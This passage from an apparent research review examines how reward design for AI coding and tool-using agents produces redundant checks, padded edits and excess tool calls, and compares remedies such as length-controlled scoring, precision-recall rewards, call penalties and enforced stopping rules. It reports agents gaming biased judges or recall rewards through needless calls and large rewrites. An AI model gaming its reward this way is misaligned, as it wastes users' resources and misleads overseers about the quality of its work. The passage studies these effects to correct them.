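An agent that goes through outcome training and then trains with the biased judge runs 2.00 redundant checks per task. Correcting the judge would remove 1.25 of them, and skipping outcome training would remove 1.20. The bias therefore multiplies redundant checks by about 2.7, and outcome training multiplies them by 2.5. Multipliers describe these effects more accurately than separate shares for the judge and the outcome reward, because the two reductions add up to more than 2.00.

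In this example, the judge is a serious problem, but replacing it with an outcome reward would not help. The original agent runs 0.80 redundant checks after training with the biased judge and 1.00 after training on outcomes.

For a fair comparison, all the training runs should weight long attempts the same way, because that choice alone can turn the credit for tool calls from positive to negative. An agent could run fewer redundant checks only because it had lost the ability to use its tools, so the researchers should also count useful checks and failed calls. They should compare the agents both on the full set of tasks and on the tasks that all of them solve, so that an agent doesn't look wasteful for attempting harder fixes.

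Finally, without further training, they could give every trained agent the same tasks under two prompts, one neutral and one that urges thoroughness. If the agents differed only under the second prompt, the judge would have made them more responsive to requests for thoroughness, and developers could avoid much of the excess by changing the prompt.

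## Can excess be discouraged without losing needed checks?

Developers can discourage excess without losing needed checks, but only if they have some information about which work is useful. A plain penalty on larger edits and extra checks can discourage useful work too. In several experiments, pressure to make fewer calls removed useful calls along with unnecessary ones.

A model can write much less unneeded code and still solve about as many tasks. Goel and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 5, which solved 80.6% of bug-fixing tasks, with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which solved 81.4%. Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini left 1.23.

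A flat penalty works only if the judge rates needed checks higher than redundant ones. Suppose the judge rates submitting the web shop fix at 0.80, a needed first test run at 0.95 and a redundant third run at 0.83. Subtracting anything between 0.03 and 0.15 from every test run makes the agent skip the third run and keep the first. But if the judge misses the repetition and rates both runs at 0.95, any penalty large enough to stop the third run also stops the first.

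### Correcting a judge's scores for length

The best-known correction comes from chat answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the 2024 method behind the AlpacaEval 2 ranking, fits a regression to a judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = difference between the models + φ × length difference + effect of the question.

The method scales the length difference and flattens extreme values, so that an extremely long answer counts little more than a very long one. It then sets the length difference to zero to predict how often each model would win if both answers were equally long. The correction raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

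The regression can wrongly discount useful additions because they make an edit longer. Suppose a fair judge compares two coding agents. On half of the tasks, their edits are the same length and each agent wins half the time. On the other half, the first agent adds a useful 20-line test and wins 70% of the time, so its overall win rate is 60%. The regression attributes the extra wins to length and predicts a 50% win rate at equal length, so the agent loses all credit for its tests. A biased judge could have given the same verdicts if the 20 lines were padding, and then the correction would have been right.

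Researchers can avoid this by measuring φ on padded copies, where usefulness stays fixed. In the earlier invented example, useful tests raised a rating by 0.10 and duplicate tests of the same length raised it by 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 leaves a credit of 0.03 for the useful tests. A correction estimated by regression on ordinary edits that mostly contain useful tests would subtract close to 0.10 and leave almost no credit. The padded-copy correction assumes that the judge overrates useful and useless lines equally.

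### Scope items and test results

A rubric item on scope specifies what kind of extra work the judge should mark down, and such items account for most of the drop in scores that Faros AI saw after padding patches. An item worded "The patch changes only the average-order function and its tests" rules out an unrelated clean-up, but it also rules out a necessary repair to the code that calls the function, and it allows five duplicate tests. An item comes closer to what developers want if it requires each change to be needed for the fix or to guard against a failure the reviewer can name.

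That wording is harder for the judge to apply, though. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about unnecessary actions with possible side effects, only 8% of its flags were correct. Adding a scope item could therefore make an overgenerous judge penalize needed work, so developers should test the item on edits with useful extras as well as on padded edits.

Developers can also calibrate the judge against executed tests, as Faros AI did when it compared scores with test results. Suppose 80% of the short edits rated 0.8 pass hidden tests, but only 60% of the long edits with that rating do. Lowering the long edits' ratings to 0.6 would make them better predictions, but it wouldn't establish that length caused the failures. And an agent that adds a useful test to a short, correct fix may move it into the long group and lose 0.2, because the hidden tests don't measure protection against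 future bugs.

Calibrating the judge once, on old edits, should be compatible with step approval. But recalibrating it throughout training on the same agent's results would gradually bring outcomes back into the reward, and step approval is meant to exclude them.

### Balancing completed work against calls

The clearest experiment on the reward itself comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*. They trained Qwen3 models to use tools on jobs made up of subtasks with known answers, so no judge had to decide whether the agent had solved one. If a job has n required subtasks and the agent solves s of them in c tool calls, then

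recall r = s / n,

precision p = s / c,

reward = 2pr / (p + r).

The reward is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and simplifies to 2s / (n + c). A job with four subtasks shows how the three measures differ:

| Attempt | Recall | Precision | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved in four calls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four solved in 12 calls | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Three solved in three calls | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
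| One solved in one call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

An agent scored on recall can make 12 calls where four would do without lowering its score. Scoring on precision instead penalizes the extra calls, but it lets the agent stop after the easiest of four subtasks, because solving one gets the same score as solving all four.

Tian and colleagues trained with each measure separately and kept everything else the same. With recall alone, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training collapsed later. With the harmonic mean, both the number of turns and the training stayed stable. The recall result is good evidence for the outcome-reward view, because the agent learned to make far too many calls even though the reward didn't involve a judge. The precision result shows that a reward can also push tool use too low.

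The harmonic mean seems to have kept tool use steady rather than reduced it. The 14-billion-parameter model took 3.1 steps per subtask before reinforcement learning and 3.2 after, while its score on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use rose from 48.5% to 58.1%. The results also depended on the training data. The agent did worst when the researchers offered it only the tools that a job required, apparently because it never had to reject one. Adding unrelated tools helped, and adding a mix of similar and dissimilar ones helped most.

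The formula also sets a threshold for making another call, though nobody chose it. One more call raises the expected reward only if its chance of solving another subtask exceeds s / (n + c), which is half the current reward. After the agent solves three subtasks in three calls, that chance must exceed about 43%. A call that only checks earlier work solves no new subtask, so it lowers the reward unless it leads the agent to correct a mistake.

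In the web shop, this would teach the agent to skip a worthwhile check. If the bug fix counts as a single subtask and the edit as one call, with a 20% chance of a fault, submitting at once gives an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. Running the tests first raises the chance of a sound fix to 94%, but the second call lowers the reward for a sound fix to 2/3, so the expected reward is 0.63, even before counting any calls needed for repairs.

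Listing "confirm the fix" as a second subtask solves this. A correct edit then scores 0.67 with no test runs, 1 with one, and 0.67 with three. But someone has to know in advance which checks a job needs.

### Charging for unneeded calls

A developer can penalize only the unneeded calls instead of counting all of them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, a correct answer earns 1, and each call that the judge considers unnecessary subtracts 0.5. The researchers used this penalty against searches triggered by an irrelevant cue. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which don't. In each experiment, they attached a cue, such as a tag suggesting a reference lookup, to all the factual questions, and the model learned to search whenever it saw the cue.

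Models trained without the penalty searched on 9.5% to 40.1% of questions that contained a cue, across three cues and two sets of mathematics questions. Models trained with the penalty searched on at most 0.3%. Accuracy on those questions was higher with the penalty in all six comparisons, for instance rising from 81.6% to 91.8% on the easier set with one of the cues. Each result comes from one short training run.

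These results are strong, but they concern web searches during arithmetic, where searching doesn't help. The paper doesn't report how the penalty affected searches on factual questions, where the agent needs them, so it doesn't show that the penalty preserves needed calls.

The judge's instructions also count double-checking as unnecessary. With a penalty of 0.5 per call, a check that the judge labels unnecessary increases the agent's expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. The first test run in the web shop raises that chance by 14 points. An agent trained with the same instructions and penalty would probably stop testing its fixes.

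Tian and colleagues used a better definition of a needed call when they selected examples for supervised training. A call had to be necessary and non-redundant given the task and everything before it. Under that definition, the first test run can count as needed and the third as redundant. However, they averaged the resulting score with six others, so a trajectory in which half the calls were redundant had its average lowered by only 0.07.

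Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, use a more general penalty when they train agents in simulated services such as shops and travel agencies:

reward = α × match with a reference sequence of calls + (1 − α) × match with the correct final state − γ × length penalty.

The researchers removed redundant calls from the reference sequences before training. They then varied α and found that weighting the two matches equally worked best, while relying on either match alone worked worse. But they kept γ fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what the length penalty contributed. A check that only reads information doesn't change the final state, so it earns credit only if the reference sequence includes it.

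### Checking whether the agent used a result

In *R²*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with the help of a cropping tool. To estimate whether a crop mattered, they replaced it with random crops from the same image and calculated how likely the model would have been to write the reasoning that followed. If that reasoning was about equally likely with the random crops, the model probably hadn't used the real one.

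The training penalized such calls, as well as every call on questions the model could reliably answer without tools. It compared penalties only among correct attempts at the same question, so it never rewarded a wrong answer for having a low penalty.

The model averaged 0.99 calls per question, 15.4% fewer than before training. A fairer comparison is with the same training without the penalties, which led to 1.13 calls, so the penalties reduced calls by 12.4%. Average accuracy was 68.1% with the penalties and 68.0% without them, but accuracy rose on four benchmarks and fell on three, including a drop from 92.2% to 89.0% on one. On questions where tools tended to lead the model to a wrong answer, accuracy rose by 13.9 points and calls fell by about a quarter.

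The method would need a change before it could assess repeated tests. If the output of the third test run were replaced with a random failure, the agent would be unlikely to write "the tests pass", so the run would look useful. The replacement has to be a result that could plausibly have occurred, given what the agent already knew. If reliable tests have already passed twice on unchanged code, the only plausible result is another pass, so the replacement makes no difference.

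### Training agents to make smaller edits

The most encouraging results are for edits. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a language for describing circuits. When the reward depended only on whether the repair passed the tests, the models solved more problems during training but also rewrote more of each program. Ke and colleagues think the models made large changes that might happen to produce a correct solution, without finding the fault.

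Training with an outcome reward seems able to produce large rewrites, though it may not explain needless comments. For the larger model, the share of Verilog repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 36.7% before this training to 8.5% after.

The researchers then added a penalty for size:

reward = 1 − β × size penalty if the repair is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

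The size penalty lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how a repair's size compares with that of the other correct repairs of the same program. As long as β is below 1, a small wrong repair can never score higher than a large correct one. The penalty applies only when a large enough share of the attempts at a program succeed, so the model can make large changes without penalty when too few attempts succeed.

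| Model size and language | Correct, ordinary reward | Correct, size penalty | Correct and minimal, ordinary reward | Correct and minimal, size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, Python | 80.5% | 79.1% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
| 7 billion, Python | 89.8% | 91.2% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion, Verilog | 47.9% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
| 7 billion, Verilog | 68.4% | 68.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

The share of correct repairs rose in three cases and fell slightly in one. The penalty therefore did almost no harm to correctness, as expected if the extra changes were unnecessary.

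In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) also found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to make small repairs. They inserted one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. After reinforcement learning, the model repaired 78.2% of programs with unfamiliar kinds of faults while changing little more than necessary, and its general coding ability didn't suffer. Supervised training on examples of small repairs worked less well, because the model overfitted to the kinds of faults it had seen. This is a reason for caution about Goel and colleagues' recommendation to delete unneeded blocks from example trajectories before supervised training. A wider range of examples might avoid the problem.

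Neither experiment shows that smaller edits are better in real projects. The tasks were designed to have a small, local repair, and the agents had no reason to add tests or documentation. In both studies, a guard against bad input counts as excess if the tests never exercise it, although a developer might want it.

### Asking for less

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for minimal changes, and this can work for small repairs. Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess change fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, where 0 means no larger than the smallest repair. The share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Ke and colleagues got less consistent results in Verilog, where a request for minimal changes raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of correct repairs from 56.7% to 68.0%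 but lowered GPT-4's from 69.5% to 56.0%.

The benefit seems to shrink in whole projects. Goel and colleagues, citing *Refine After Generation*, report that prompts for minimal patches barely help at that scale. This may be because most of the extra edits in whole-project bug fixes are tests, which an agent can add while keeping all the original code. *Refine After Generation* instead trains a separate small model to rewrite each patch after the agent has finished.

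Models told to make fewer tool calls often skip ones they need. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of easy tasks that models can mostly do without tools, such as small sums, and hard tasks that they almost never can, such as answering questions about invented events. They told six models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. They divided the change in accuracy by the reduction in calls per task.

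Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 points of accuracy for each call saved on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. The prompt had cut needed calls along with needless ones. Llama 3.3 70B, however, gained a little accuracy on easy and medium tasks and lost only half a point per saved call on hard ones. It had been making almost two calls per easy task, so it may have had more needless calls to cut. A gentler instruction to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing.

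Asking the models to think first about whether they needed a tool helped some of them on easy tasks but not enough on hard ones. With this prompt, Llama 3.3 70B described tool calls instead of making them, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

The models' internal activations apparently already contained the information needed to decide whether to call a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations from just before it responded. Given one task that the model could do alone and one that it couldn't, the classifier identified the one it couldn't at least 89% of the time. The researchers used the classifier's prediction to start the model's response with a sentence saying whether it needed a tool. Calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. This method requires access to the model's activations, and it predicts only whether a task needs a tool, not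 whether the agent should repeat a check.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule limits how long an agent can continue. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool and deliberately made the tool fail. In some conditions the tool returned irrelevant text every time, and in others it recovered after one to three failures. In the conditions where it recovered, an agent that gave up at the first bad result would miss useful evidence.

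The agents recognised the problem but rarely acted on it. When the researchers asked about a failing tool's results, the agents called them useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 right when forced to answer at that point.

Writing the stopping rule or a price per search into the prompt had only a partial effect. Telling the smaller models how many actions they had left made most of them wait until the last action. When the researchers doubled the action limit, these models made about twice as many calls to a failing tool, and their answers were no better.

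The rule worked when the program that runs the agent enforced it. After five consecutive results that the agent judged useless, the program allowed it only to answer. Success with a failing tool rose for every model. Averaged over all conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate when told its budget instead, but enforcement stopped the agents from using up whatever budget they had.

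The rule kept useful searches partly because the tool always recovered within three failures or not at all. It would have cut off a tool that recovered after six. For repeated tests, a program can apply a more precise rule by refusing to rerun a command when neither the code nor its inputs have changed. If the tests are reliable, this never removes a needed check, and it requires no judgment from a model.

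### What information each remedy needs

The remedies that preserve useful work generally need more information:

| Remedy | Information it needs | Useful work it may discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled scoring | Size of each edit | Useful tests and safeguards |
| Scope items | What the task requires | Necessary changes elsewhere |
| Calibration against tests | Test results for many rated edits | Anything the tests don't cover |
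| Harmonic mean of recall and precision | Required subtasks and which ones the agent solved | Checks that nobody listed as subtasks |
| Charge for unneeded calls | A judgment about each call | Double-checks, if the definition excludes them |
| Size penalty on correct repairs | Which repairs are correct | Safeguards that the tests don't exercise |
| Prompt to use fewer tools | None | Needed calls on hard tasks |
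| Enforced stopping rule | The agent's judgment of each result | Searches with a tool that recovers late |
| Block on exact repeats | Whether the code or inputs have changed | Repeats of unreliable tests |

Nobody seems to have tried any of these remedies when the only reward is a judge's approval of each step. The penalty in *Spurious Tool Use* comes closest, because a judge rates each call without waiting for the outcome. But the training adds those ratings together and combines them with a reward for the final answer. The size penalty on correct repairs and the penalties in *R²* cannot be applied directly in that setting, since both depend on which attempts succeeded.

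Penalizing unneeded checks without rewarding needed ones would also fail under step approval. If the judge subtracts 0.5 for an unneeded check and adds nothing for a needed one, the agent never gains by checking. Penalties alone can work in a system like Lean4AgenticRL because its outcome reward gives the agent a reason to do the work. Under step approval, the judge has to rate a needed check higher than stopping.

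One way to do this is to ask the judge for two probabilities: that the fix still contains a fault, and that the proposed check would find it. A program would then subtract the penalty for running the check from the check's value, as in the earlier table. The developer would set that penalty and the penalty for shipping a fault, and the program would give an exact repeat a value of zero. The first test run would then score 1.8 and a repeat −1, compared with 0 for stopping.

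The judge could still misestimate the probabilities. If it put the chance of a fault after a passing run at 0.10 instead of 0.07, it would score a second, independent check at 0.4 when the true value is −0.02. The agent would then run a check it should have skipped, but would lose only 0.02. A judge that kept its estimate at 0.20 after every pass would do more damage, because it would approve one new kind of check after another.
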